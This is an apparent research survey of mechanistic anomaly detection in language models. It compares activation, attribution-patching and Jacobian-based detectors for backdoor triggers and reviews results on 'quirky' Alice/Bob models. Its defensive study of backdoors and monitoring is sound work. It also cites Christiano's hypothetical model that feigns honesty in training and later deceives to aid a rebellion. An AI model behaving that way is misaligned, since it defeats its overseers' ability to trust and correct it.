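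A single backward pass, which works back from the output, gives the gradients for every component. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda says the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. He estimates that this is about 1/30,000 of the compute needed to test every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Within a layer, the estimated effect of replacing all the heads is the sum of their separate estimated effects. This does not hold across layers, because later heads depend on earlier ones.

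Attribution patching in its original form needs a second prompt chosen to bring out the difference under study. A detector cannot use it this way, because that prompt would have to be an example of the abnormal behaviour, and much of the problem would already be solved if the defender had one. Johnston and colleagues instead replace activations with values typical of the trusted set. They believe they were the first to use attribution patching to make features for this kind of task.

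Their output number is the difference between the model's scores, or logits, for "Yes" and "No". For each attention head they tried several features:

- Mean ablation replaces the head's activation with its mean and records the estimated effect. With 32 heads in a layer, this gives 32 numbers per layer.
- The principal-component version changes the activation only along its top ten principal components, setting its position in each of them to the average.
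- The gradient norm is the length of the head's gradient, √(0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.58 in the example above. It ignores both the activation and the direction of the gradient.
- Probe shift brings in a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads an intermediate layer and predicts the model's answer. It estimates how much changes to earlier heads would disturb the probe.

Mean ablation can miss effects that the principal-component version detects, because contributions from different directions can cancel. In the earlier example, the change of −1 in the first coordinate contributes −0.5 and the change of +1 in the second contributes −0.3. If the gradient were (0.5, 0.5) instead, the contributions would be −0.5 and +0.5. Mean ablation would give an effect of zero, while separate features for the two directions would show that both matter.

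Probe shift has two definitions. In an earlier write-up, EleutherAI subtracted the estimated effect on the probe's output from the estimated effect on the model's output. The later paper measures how much interventions could reduce the probe's accuracy. The earlier version seems closer to the idea of an abnormal reason. If a head strongly affects the final answer but hardly affects a probe that tracked the answer well on trusted inputs, the answer may be reaching the output by an unusual route.

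All these features describe heads, but a transformer also contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that process each token separately, and the relevant difference may lie there. EleutherAI looked for it with edge attribution patching, a method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* by Syed, Rager and Conmy. The method estimates how much one component affects the output through a particular later component by multiplying the change in the first component's output by the gradient at the second one's input. On several question sets, the connection between the last two MLPs appeared to account for much of the switch between Alice's answers and Bob's. EleutherAI could not have found this connection by patching the heads. But the search swapped activations between matched Alice and Bob prompts, so it was a diagnosis that relied on known anomalies, not a detector.

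### The size of a Jacobian

Head-level features discard a lot of information, but they are much smaller than the full Jacobian. Between two layers of 4,096 activations each, the Jacobian has 4,096² entries, or about 16.8 million, for each token. At four bytes per entry, 1,000 trusted examples take up 67 gigabytes even if the defender keeps only one token from each. A Mahalanobis distance on all the entries would need a covariance matrix with about 280 trillion entries, and 1,000 examples can provide information about at most 999 directions. Calculating the Jacobian also takes a lot of compute, because a backward pass gives the gradient of only one number, so the usual method needs 4,096 passes, one for each row.

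Examining one direction at a time takes much less computation than computing the full Jacobian J. If v is a direction in the later layer, a single backward pass gives vᵀJ, which shows how each earlier activation affects movement along v. The gradient of the "Yes" minus "No" score is one such projection, with v chosen because it determines the answer. A defender with no particular direction in mind can draw several at random. With suitable scaling, the average squared length of vᵀJ over these directions estimates the sum of the squares of all the entries in J. This measures the Jacobian's overall size without computing the full matrix, although two very different Jacobians can have the same size.

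*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) keeps the individual connections but reduces their number. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of features from a large dictionary. Farnik and colleagues train one on the activations entering an MLP and another on those leaving it, and compute the Jacobian from the first set of features to the second. With about 32,000 features on each side and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobian would have around a trillion entries. But Farnik and colleagues limit each autoencoder to 32 active features per token, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries matter for each token. A penalty during training pushes most of these towards zero, so that each output feature depends on few input features.

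The Jacobian entries predict the effects of more than tiny changes. When Farnik and colleagues reduced an active input feature by 1, a large change given the median value of 2.5, the entry almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of input-output feature pairs. Jacobians from trained models were much sparser than those from models with randomly reset weights, which suggests that the Jacobians reflect something learned in training.

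Turning this method into a detector would take some work. It covers one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues tested it on the small Pythia models, with at most 410 million parameters. When two tokens activate different features, their 1,024 entries also fall in different cells of the full table, so many of one token's entries have no counterpart in the other's.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector that scores full Jacobians. Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of feature, but all their gradients were of a single number, either the model's answer or a probe's output. In experiments that compare "activations" with "local computation", "local computation" nearly always means one of these summaries, and we can't infer from a summary's poor result how a full Jacobian would have performed.

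### From features to a score

Once each input has a list of attribution scores, the rules for activations apply without change. Suppose two heads have average gradient-times-activation scores of 1.0 and 0.2 on trusted inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation between them. A new input has scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The total is still 1.2, so the heads' combined contribution to the answer is normal, but most of it now comes from the second head instead of the first. This shift triggers the alarm because each score is seven standard deviations from its mean, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 7² + 7² = 98, compared with about 2 for a typical trusted input.

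Johnston and colleagues calculated Mahalanobis distances and local outlier factors in this way, and EleutherAI also used the quantum entropy score for offline detection. Having few features helps because the defender can estimate a 32 × 32 covariance matrix from a few hundred trusted examples, whereas a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs thousands. EleutherAI also tried joining the effects from all layers into one list, so that the covariance matrix would include how the effects of heads in different layers normally vary together, but this requires more trusted data.

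The usual scoring rules may suit attribution scores less well than activations. Each attribution score is built from products of a gradient and an activation (or a change in one), and the product of two bell-shaped quantities is generally not bell-shaped. If both vary around zero, their product has more values close to zero and more extreme ones, so a threshold that assumes a Gaussian distribution will be wrong. In EleutherAI's plots for the city-population questions, the first-layer effects for Bob prompts were far more spread out along the leading direction than those for Alice prompts, but they did not form a separate group there. A score based on distance from the mean catches the extreme points of such a cloud but misses those near the centre. UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible, did separate the two kinds of prompt.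 EleutherAI was surprised that the local outlier factor, which also relies on neighbours, did not do better there, and suggested that attribution features might need more sophisticated scoring rules.

A defender can also combine the two kinds of evidence, either by averaging their anomaly scores or by joining the features into one list before scoring. If the score is a Mahalanobis distance, each independent direction in the joined list adds about 1 to the squared distance on normal inputs. With 4,096 activations and 32 effects, the effects therefore account for less than 1% of the total, and ordinary variation in the activations can hide even a large change in the effects.

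Weight gradients have one entry for every weight, so a language model's have billions, and fitting a distribution to them is infeasible. The defender can instead use an influence function to compare the new input with each trusted example, and average the results. An input that has little in common with any trusted example then counts as abnormal.

### Where gradients mislead

Attribution patching treats the model as linear between the actual activation and the replacement, so it works best when the two are close. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates agreed well with the effects of real replacements for individual head outputs. They were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP, where a replacement changes much more of what the later layers receive. This is a good reason for detectors to use head-level effects.

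The error can be severe where a function has flattened out. When only one token's attention score varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid of that score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. Changing the score to −6 would reduce the weight by 0.995, but the linear estimate is a reduction of 0.03. Kramár and colleagues found many components that attribution patching wrongly rated as unimportant, apparently for this reason. They recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less extra compute than two forward passes. The problem could matter for backdoors, because a trigger that received all of a head's attention would put the attention weight in a flat region of the sigmoid.

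Kramár and colleagues also describe errors from cancellation. A component's direct effect on the output may oppose its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of its true size. To reduce these errors, they repeat the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This needs one extra backward pass per layer, which is acceptable in research but takes a lot of compute for a detector that checks every input.

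Gradients can also be noisy. In the ReLU example, the input (1.01, 1) has an output of 2.02 and a Jacobian of (2, 0), while (0.99, 1) has an output of 1.99 and a Jacobian of (1, 1). The inputs and outputs are nearly the same, but the Jacobians are very different because the inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary where the ReLU switches on or off. If trusted inputs often lie near such boundaries, their gradients will vary widely for reasons unrelated to a change of mechanism, and an abnormal gradient will be harder to spot. Golden's remark about strong curvature suggests this could be a serious problem across a whole transformer. Farnik and colleagues' results are more encouraging, but they concern a single MLP, described in terms of features chosen partly to make that description simple.

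The choice of output number also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the difference between two logits because most effects add up on that scale. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. With two possible answers, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure, so a detector built on probabilities might mostly be measuring confidence. To use a logit difference, the defender must know in advance which answers to compare, which is easy for yes-or-no questions and hard for open-ended text. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus in the literature on how to do even ordinary activation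 patching.

The replacement value is also a choice. If a head's activation is (2, 0) on one kind of trusted question and (0, 2) on another, the mean of the two is (1, 1), which the head may never produce. The estimated effect is then the model's response to an unnatural state. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using only activations from real prompts, but a detector doing the same would need a rule for choosing the prompt.

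Redundancy is harder to fix, because it affects exact replacements as well as estimates. Nanda points out that when either of two components is enough to produce an answer, replacing one of them changes nothing. This happens in the toy network from the start, which computes max(w, c) from wings and a checkerboard. For a photograph of a real aeroplane with a slightly faded checkerboard, w = 1 and c = 0.9. The gradient is (1, 0), as for an ordinary aeroplane, and removing the checkerboard does not change the output. A detector based on gradients or replacements would therefore pass the picture as normal, even though the checkerboard alone would have produced nearly the same output. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the reason for an answer includes a mechanism that could have produced it but was not needed.

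## Do Jacobians contain anything that activations lack?

In the toy network that computes max(w, c), we can compute the gradient from the activations. The gradient depends only on whether w or c is larger, so a backward pass adds no information about the input beyond w and c. The same is true of any network with fixed weights, with some qualifications about which activations the detector records. Even so, a detector that uses the gradient can succeed where one that uses the activations fails, and vice versa.

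### What one layer determines

Let h stand for all the activations in a layer. The later layers apply a fixed function F to them, so the output is y = F(h). The downstream Jacobian, J(h) = ∂F/∂h, is then also a function of h. If A records whether the input is normal or abnormal, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(J(h); A) ≤ I(h; A),

where I is Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Adding the Jacobian to the activations doesn't help either, because I(h, J(h); A) = I(h; A).

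In a transformer, h has to include the residual stream at every token position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this stream as the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the model's next-token prediction depends on nothing else in a given layer. When they took the residual stream from a prompt about the capital of Australia and inserted it into a run on a question about the language of France, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as for the Australian prompt, whichever layer they used. If some layers restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, the calculation also needs each token's place in the window, but this depends only on the token's position, which the defender knows.

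The argument does not cover the upstream Jacobian, ∂h/∂x, which describes how the layer's activations respond to the input x. Suppose a layer contains only the number max(w, c), where w measures the presence of wings and c the presence of a checkerboard. Either wings or a checkerboard can make this number 1. Everything downstream is then the same in both cases, but the upstream gradients differ. A detector that reads only this layer misses the difference, but if it also reads the previous layer, which contains w and c, it has all the information in the upstream gradient.

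In a language model, the activations of a single layer may in principle determine even the upstream Jacobian. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, assuming random starting weights, smooth components and ordinary gradient descent. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. The last token's activations therefore identify the whole prompt, and with it every Jacobian in the network. The proof does not cover weights that an attacker sets by hand, since giving two tokens the same starting vector makes them indistinguishable.

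This information is hard to extract. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the closest two prompts were only 0.001 apart in the first layer. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the activations at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise takes it as settled that there is a single correct answer and treats computing it as the difficulty. Calculating a Mahalanobis distance does not involve recovering the prompt.

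This matters because detectors for language models often read only one position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that attention heads can retrieve information many layers after the model stored it at an earlier token. If a head retrieves information about a trigger word in layer 20, the last token's activations in layer 16 may contain little of it. The gradient at the last token can still reflect that information. Suppose the output is a × b, where a is an activation at the last token and b is one at the trigger word. The gradient with respect to a is b, which comes from a position the detector did not read. The defender could record b directly, but prompts differ in length and wording, so it is hard to match earlier positions across prompts.

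### Why a redundant measurement can help

Mutual information describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider an observer limited to a set V of prediction rules. For such an observer, the usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

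where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, measured as log loss, that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore increases usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general: computing one creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

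A Jacobian can help a simple detector in this way, but anomaly detection differs from the setting of Xu and colleagues. Their measure assumes that the observer uses the best rule in V, which in practice must be learned from examples of both outcomes. A detector has no abnormal examples, so even if a very simple rule would separate normal inputs from abnormal ones, the defender may have no way to tell which rule it is.

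The Jacobian narrows the choice of how to weight different directions in activation space, because computing it uses the weights of the later layers, which a distance between activations ignores. Two networks could produce identical activations in one layer and then use them differently, and an activation detector at that layer would give every input the same score in both. The Jacobian shows which directions affect the output, so a detector can give them more weight. Sensitivity to the network's weights provides another weighting, since the loss rises sharply when those weights change in some directions and hardly at all in others.

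### A network with 100 features

Suppose a layer has 100 independent features, each with a bell-shaped distribution on trusted inputs. One feature, h₁, responds to wings and has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Another, h₂, responds to checkerboard-like patterns and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The other 98 have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no effect on the output, which is

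y = max(h₁, h₂).

On trusted inputs, the output is nearly always h₁ and therefore close to 1. Now consider an input with a trigger, for which h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.0. The output is 1.0, as usual. The expected squared Mahalanobis distance is

(0.9 − 1)²/0.1² + (1.0 − 0)²/0.4² + 98 = 1 + 6.25 + 98 ≈ 105,

where 98 is the average contribution of the irrelevant features. Trusted inputs have an average squared distance of 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The triggered input is therefore only about a third of a standard deviation above the average, and the detector's AUROC for such inputs is about 0.60, not far above chance.

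The gradient with respect to (h₁, h₂) changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). On trusted inputs this happens only when h₂ is larger than h₁, about 0.8% of the time. A detector that flags the change has an AUROC of 0.996. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, the detector still raises nearly 80 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

The activations contained enough information to do equally well, since the gradient changes exactly when h₂ exceeds h₁. A defender who knew that only these two features affected the output could also have measured distance using only those two. The triggered input's squared distance would then be 7.25, compared with an average of 2, and only 2.7% of trusted inputs would exceed it. Most of the gradient's advantage in this example comes from ignoring the 98 irrelevant features.

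The detector needs the gradient at the new input because a feature that matters only when a trigger is present looks unimportant on trusted inputs. The average gradient for h₂ on the trusted set is only 0.008, so weighting each activation by its average gradient on that set would almost eliminate the feature that the trigger uses.

Now suppose that the same layer feeds a network that adds the two features instead:

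y = h₁ + h₂.

An input with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 gives an output of 1, which is the average on trusted inputs. The checkerboard feature has completely replaced the wings, but the gradient is (1, 1), as it is for every input to this network. A detector that used only the Jacobian would do no better than guessing. The squared Mahalanobis distance, however, rises to

(0 − 1)²/0.1² + (1 − 0)²/0.4² + 98 = 100 + 6.25 + 98 ≈ 204,

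more than seven standard deviations above the trusted average, so the activation detector catches the input easily.

Gradient times activation detects the change in both networks. A typical trusted input has scores of about (1, 0) for the two features, and each triggered input has scores of (0, 1). In the network that adds the features, the squared distance between a triggered input's scores and the trusted mean is about 106, compared with an average of 2 for trusted inputs. The irrelevant features always score 0, so they add no noise.

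An activation detector can also raise an alarm when the reason for the answer has not changed. Setting one of the irrelevant features of a normal input to 10, in either network, raises the expected squared distance to about 199, again seven standard deviations above average, but leaves the output, the gradient and the gradient-times-activation scores unchanged. This is a false alarm if the detector is meant to judge the reason for this answer. The judgement is harder in a language model, because an activation that has no effect on the next word may still affect a later one.

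Real features are rarely independent, so the two kinds of detector may differ less in practice than in these examples. Johnston and colleagues found that the detectors' scores tended to be correlated.

### Features that explain the output

ARC's researchers doubt that any distance between activations will be enough. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the group's work, raises two objections. First, simple outlier detection treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance weights directions unequally, but not by their effect on the output. Second, whether an input is abnormal may not be a linear function of the activations.

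Neyman does not mention Jacobians. The first objection does not apply to them, since they measure the effect on the output, but the second does, because a Jacobian is itself a linear approximation. ARC hopes instead to find features that causally explain why the model performs well on the trusted data, and then to look for outliers in those features. Neyman's example of a simple feature of this kind is the product of three activations.

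A small network shows why such a feature might be necessary. Suppose the output is the product of six activations, each of which is either 1 or −1:

y = abcdef.

On trusted inputs, the individual signs vary, but abc and def are both always 1. On a triggered input, abc and def are both −1, but the output is still 1.

On trusted inputs, every activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 6 for every input, with or without the trigger. The gradient with respect to a is bcdef, which equals a whenever the output is 1. The same holds for the other five activations, so the gradient vector equals the activation vector and has the same distance. Gradient times activation is 1 for every feature on every input. All three detectors therefore fail, although the product abc perfectly separates inputs with the trigger from those without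 it.

If the network computed abc as an intermediate step, a detector could find the anomaly in a later layer's activations. But the network might instead compute ad, be and cf and multiply those, in which case no activation would equal abc. A nearest-neighbour method could detect the unfamiliar combination of signs if these six features were the only ones, but not easily if there were also 94 irrelevant features.

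In the scheme Neyman describes, the explanatory features must also predict how well the model will do on the new input. If they correctly predict that it will do well, the usual reasons are sufficient and the input passes. If the model does well but the features did not predict it, the defender flags the input.

By this standard, the defender would probably not flag the first triggered input, even though its gradient changed. The usual explanation for an output near 1 is that h₁ is near 1. With h₁ = 0.9, that explanation predicts an output of 0.9, close to the actual 1.0. The gradient changed because h₂ was slightly larger than h₁, but the output would have been almost the same without the checkerboard. In the network that adds the features, the usual explanation predicts an output of 0 when h₁ = 0, so the defender would flag the input.

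ARC also wants explanations to help detect models that deceive their developers. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano imagines a model that predicts videos honestly during training because it must do so to survive, and later gives false predictions to help a rebellion. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the model. In training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays constant; later, they vary because its strategy varies. Christiano hopes that an explanation of the variation would distinguish the two behaviours even if a list of active components did not.

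### Testing every plausible explanation

Christiano's rule for separate ways in which a diamond can look safe extends to explanations in general. Let π be an explanation of some effect on the trusted data, and let a sub-explanation π′ keep some of the mechanisms in π and ignore the others. As in the simpler rule, a sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect. The score of a new input x\* is

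s(x\*) = min E(π′, x\*), over all plausibly good π′,

where E(π′, x\*) is the fraction of the effect on x\* that π′ explains. A low score means that some plausible account of the normal reasons fails on this input.

In the network that computes max(h₁, h₂), the explanation has two parts, one for each feature. On trusted inputs, h₁ alone accounts for about 99.9% of the average output, so with ε = 1%, the sub-explanation that keeps only h₁ is plausibly good. It explains 90% of the output when h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.0, so the score is 0.9. When h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, it explains none of it, and the score is 0. But with ε = 0.05%, no plausibly good sub-explanation leaves out h₂, and both inputs get a score of 1. The defender has to choose an ε larger than the share of the effect that bad mechanisms contribute on the trusted data, without knowing that share.

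Like the simpler rule, the test can flag reasons that are normal but rare. Christiano gives the extreme example of a behaviour with a billion equally important causes and an ε of one in a billion. A sub-explanation can then omit any one cause, so the test flags an input on which the diamond looks safe because of "object permanence type 79927168". It would also flag every other input that depended on a single cause. Christiano thinks such errors can be managed by reducing ε or by asking the AI for plans whose reasons occur in their normal proportions. But reducing ε requires a trusted set with even less tampering.

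A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as part of an explanation. Christiano's test works only if choosing parts is like picking terms from a sum. Suppose instead that a sub-explanation could be any rule, such as "h₁ determines the output, except when feature 57 is between 0.31 and 0.32". Only about 0.4% of trusted inputs fall in that range, so the rule is plausibly good when ε is 1%, but it explains nothing about a new input in that range. Someone could write a similar exception for any input, so the test would flag every input.

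*MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on the problem, proposes penalising complexity to keep explanations from covering more than one mechanism. A penalty would also discourage arbitrary exceptions, but the notes leave open how to set it. If a model behaves well except under one rare condition, an explanation that omits the condition is simpler but slightly less accurate than one that includes it, so the strength of the penalty determines which is preferred.

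A network's output also isn't always a sum of contributions from its parts. In the network that computes h₁ + h₂, the gradient-times-activation scores add up to the output, so each score naturally measures one part's contribution. In the network that multiplies six activations, removing any one of them reduces the output to zero, so it makes no sense to ask what share each contributed. ARC describes what it wants as "a nonlinear form of attribution". When contributions don't add, the effect of leaving out one part depends on which others remain. A defender might then have to check each combination of parts separately, and an explanation with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ combinations.

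It is also unclear what form an explanation should take. One candidate is a probability distribution over the model's activations. *MAD Agenda* reports Neyman's objection that this is too restrictive, because such a distribution must either exclude every set of activations that no input could produce or give some probability to sets that are internally inconsistent. In 2022, ARC was working on backdoor detection in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the model's output varies on the training set. Covariance propagation estimates how the activations in each layer vary together, using the same estimates for the previous layer.

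Even with a satisfactory definition, someone would have to find the explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the group's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it was, so if gradient descent can produce a behaviour, it can also produce the explanation. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

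Researchers can try a cruder version of the test without a theory. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels suggest searching a limited space for any explanation that works on the trusted data but not on the new input, and flagging the input if the search finds one. They cite ASSET, an existing backdoor defence, as an example. The choice of search space then replaces a definition of "mechanism". A space that allows exceptions like the one for feature 57 makes the test flag every input, while a space of only linear functions of the activations cannot express the difference between abc = 1 and abc = −1.

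## Which kind did better on language models trained to answer in two ways?

To compare the two kinds of detector fairly, researchers need a model that can reach the same answer in two ways and a record of which way it used each time. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that nearly meet these requirements. EleutherAI then used the same kind of model for the most direct comparison so far between activations and attribution scores.

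### Alice and Bob

A quirky language model answers correctly when the prompt names Alice and follows a faulty rule when it names Bob. In one task, the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, and Bob's rule is to say yes to cities with an eastern longitude and no to all others. This rule gives the wrong answer for Sydney and New York but the right one for Tokyo and Buenos Aires. For Tokyo and Buenos Aires, the model gives the same answer under either name, although the answer depends on latitude only when the prompt names Alice.

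Mallen and colleagues made 12 tasks of this kind. In the five arithmetic tasks, the model has to say whether a calculation is right. Bob adds one to the first digit of the true result, so he thinks 27 + 35 is 72. In the sentiment task, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. In natural language inference (NLI), the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". In SciQ, a set of science questions, Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage.

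Each task also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. The trusted set contains only Alice's answers to easy questions, and the detector has to tell Bob's answers to hard questions from Alice's. This setup imitates the situation of a supervisor who can check a model's work only on easy cases. It also means a detector can fail by treating difficulty itself as abnormal.

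The first results looked very good. Mallen and colleagues used only Alice's easy questions to train a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer from its activations, then calculated a Mahalanobis distance on the probe outputs. The best versions of this method had an average AUROC of 0.95, and most of the shortfall from a perfect 1.0 came from three tasks on which the model behaved much the same for both personas.

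But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by detecting the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished abnormal questions from normal ones. With the new names, an activation detector did worse or no better on every task except modular addition (addition where the total wraps around to zero at 113).

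They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. For each model they compared three kinds of feature: residual-stream activations, attribution scores for the attention heads, and probe shift, which concerns the heads' effects on an intermediate probe.

### The averages

The table gives the mean AUROC of the online detectors. The "same answer" columns cover only questions on which Alice and Bob agree.

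| Feature | Scoring rule | Mistral, all | Mistral, same answer | Llama, all | Llama, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.730 | 0.747 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.639 | 0.682 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
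| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.652 | 0.696 |

On Mistral the three kinds of feature score about the same, yet Johnston and colleagues write that detectors based on attribution were worse overall. Their task-by-task results give this some support. They have no activation scores on Mistral for squaring, an easy task on which attribution scored 0.966 and probe shift 0.976 with the local outlier factor. Over the nine tasks with scores for all three features, activations average 0.846, attribution 0.837 and probe shift 0.838. These differences are too small to matter much, but attribution and probe shift no longer have the slight lead they have in the table.

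The 0.816 for activations with the Mahalanobis distance may also be too low. In an earlier write-up of the Mistral experiments, EleutherAI gave 0.871 for the same combination, which would make it the best online detector on that model. The later paper doesn't explain the change. Its task-by-task tables leave out this detector's score with all layers combined, which the earlier tables include, so the two averages may not measure the same thing.

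On Llama, activations have a clearer lead. However, the averages include SciQ, NLI and the hemisphere task, on which Llama never learned to answer differently for the two personas, so there was little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues say they left out such combinations of model and task, but the averages match the task-by-task scores only if these tasks are included. Over the other seven tasks, activations average 0.857 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.843 with the local outlier factor. With the local outlier factor, probe shift averages 0.848 and attribution 0.829.

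Attribution with the Mahalanobis distance still averages only 0.703 on those seven tasks, so the choice of scoring rule matters more for attribution than for activations. This would be expected if attribution scores are far from normally distributed.

Activations have their largest lead in offline detection, where the detector can also use the unlabelled test batch. On Mistral, EleutherAI found that the quantum entropy score averaged an AUROC of 0.936 with activations, compared with 0.840 for the best attribution variant and 0.864 for the best probe-shift variant. With activations, the AUROC rounded to 1.000 on six of nine tasks. Bob's rule is a single unusual strategy, so his prompts tend to shift the activations in a common direction, which the detector can find from the batch. The advantage would probably be smaller if every anomaly were of a different kind.

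### When the personas give the same answer

The questions on which Alice and Bob agree best test whether a detector responds to the reason for an answer, because the answer doesn't reveal which persona gave it. On Mistral, with the local outlier factor, activations score 0.841 on these questions, attribution 0.844 and probe shift 0.860. The missing squaring task affects these averages too. The earlier results give separate scores for these questions on each task, and the averages over nine shared tasks are 0.841 for activations, 0.829 for attribution and 0.842 for probe shift. Activations with the Mahalanobis distance score 0.866.

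Attribution did worse on average when the personas agreed than when they disagreed, but low scores on two tasks obscure this difference in the overall averages. On SciQ and sentiment, all three features did poorly with the local outlier factor, and attribution scored below 0.4 on questions where the personas disagreed. Over the other seven shared tasks, attribution averages 0.96 when the personas disagree and 0.91 when they agree, while activations average 0.91 and 0.90. On the question about city populations, attribution scores 0.97 when the personas disagree and 0.86 when they agree.

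One possible explanation is that the model computes the correct answer even when Bob is asking, then overrides it if Bob's rule gives a different one. Mallen and colleagues found evidence for the first half. In the middle layers of their models, probes trained on Alice's easy questions could often recover the correct answer to hard questions in Bob's prompts, with an AUROC of up to 0.79, although the model's output followed Bob's rule. Whatever overrides the correct answer would have a large effect on the output, so attribution would detect it. When Bob's rule gives the correct answer, there is nothing to override, and removing the rule would change little.

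This is the same redundancy problem as with the faded checkerboard on the real aeroplane. It would limit attribution in the cases where the output doesn't help. It also casts some doubt on the label, since a model that works out the correct answer before applying Bob's rule has partly used the normal mechanism. Nobody has checked whether this happens in these models, but the pattern of results is consistent with it.

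### Tasks on which attribution helped

Attribution did best on NLI with Mistral. With the local outlier factor, it scored 0.957, while activations scored 0.513, close to guessing. On questions where the personas gave the same answer, attribution scored 0.930 and activations 0.525 in the earlier set of results. In offline detection, attribution reached 0.960 and activations 0.814.

NLI prompts contain pairs of sentences on many subjects, so the activations probably vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the rule. Attribution ignores variation that doesn't affect the answer, as gradients did in the example with 98 irrelevant features. If this explanation is right, the same result should appear on movie or product reviews, but the evidence there is mixed. On the sentiment task with Llama, probe shift scored 0.741 with the local outlier factor, attribution 0.659 and activations 0.488. With Mistral,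 activations scored 0.658, attribution 0.432 and probe shift 0.409.

A score below 0.5 means that the detector rated Alice's answers to hard reviews as more abnormal than Bob's. This could happen if moving from easy to hard reviews changed the attribution scores more than changing the persona did. Even on Llama, the result depended on the scoring rule, since attribution with the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.322. Llama never learned Bob's rule for NLI, so we can't tell whether attribution's success on NLI would have carried over to a second model. A defender therefore could not have known in advance which feature to use.

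Probe shift had the advantage of depending less on the choice of layer. On the city-population questions, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.635 for individual layers, but 1.000 when EleutherAI combined all the layers. Probe shift averaged 0.932 for individual layers and had an AUROC of 0.948 for all of them combined. EleutherAI tentatively suggests that a change to the first layer could remove the information that the persona was Bob-like, which would affect the probes throughout the network.

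### Features that repeat each other

Johnston and colleagues also tried other ways of describing Llama's activations, including the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest score counts the features that are active on the new question but were never active on a trusted one. Its mean AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

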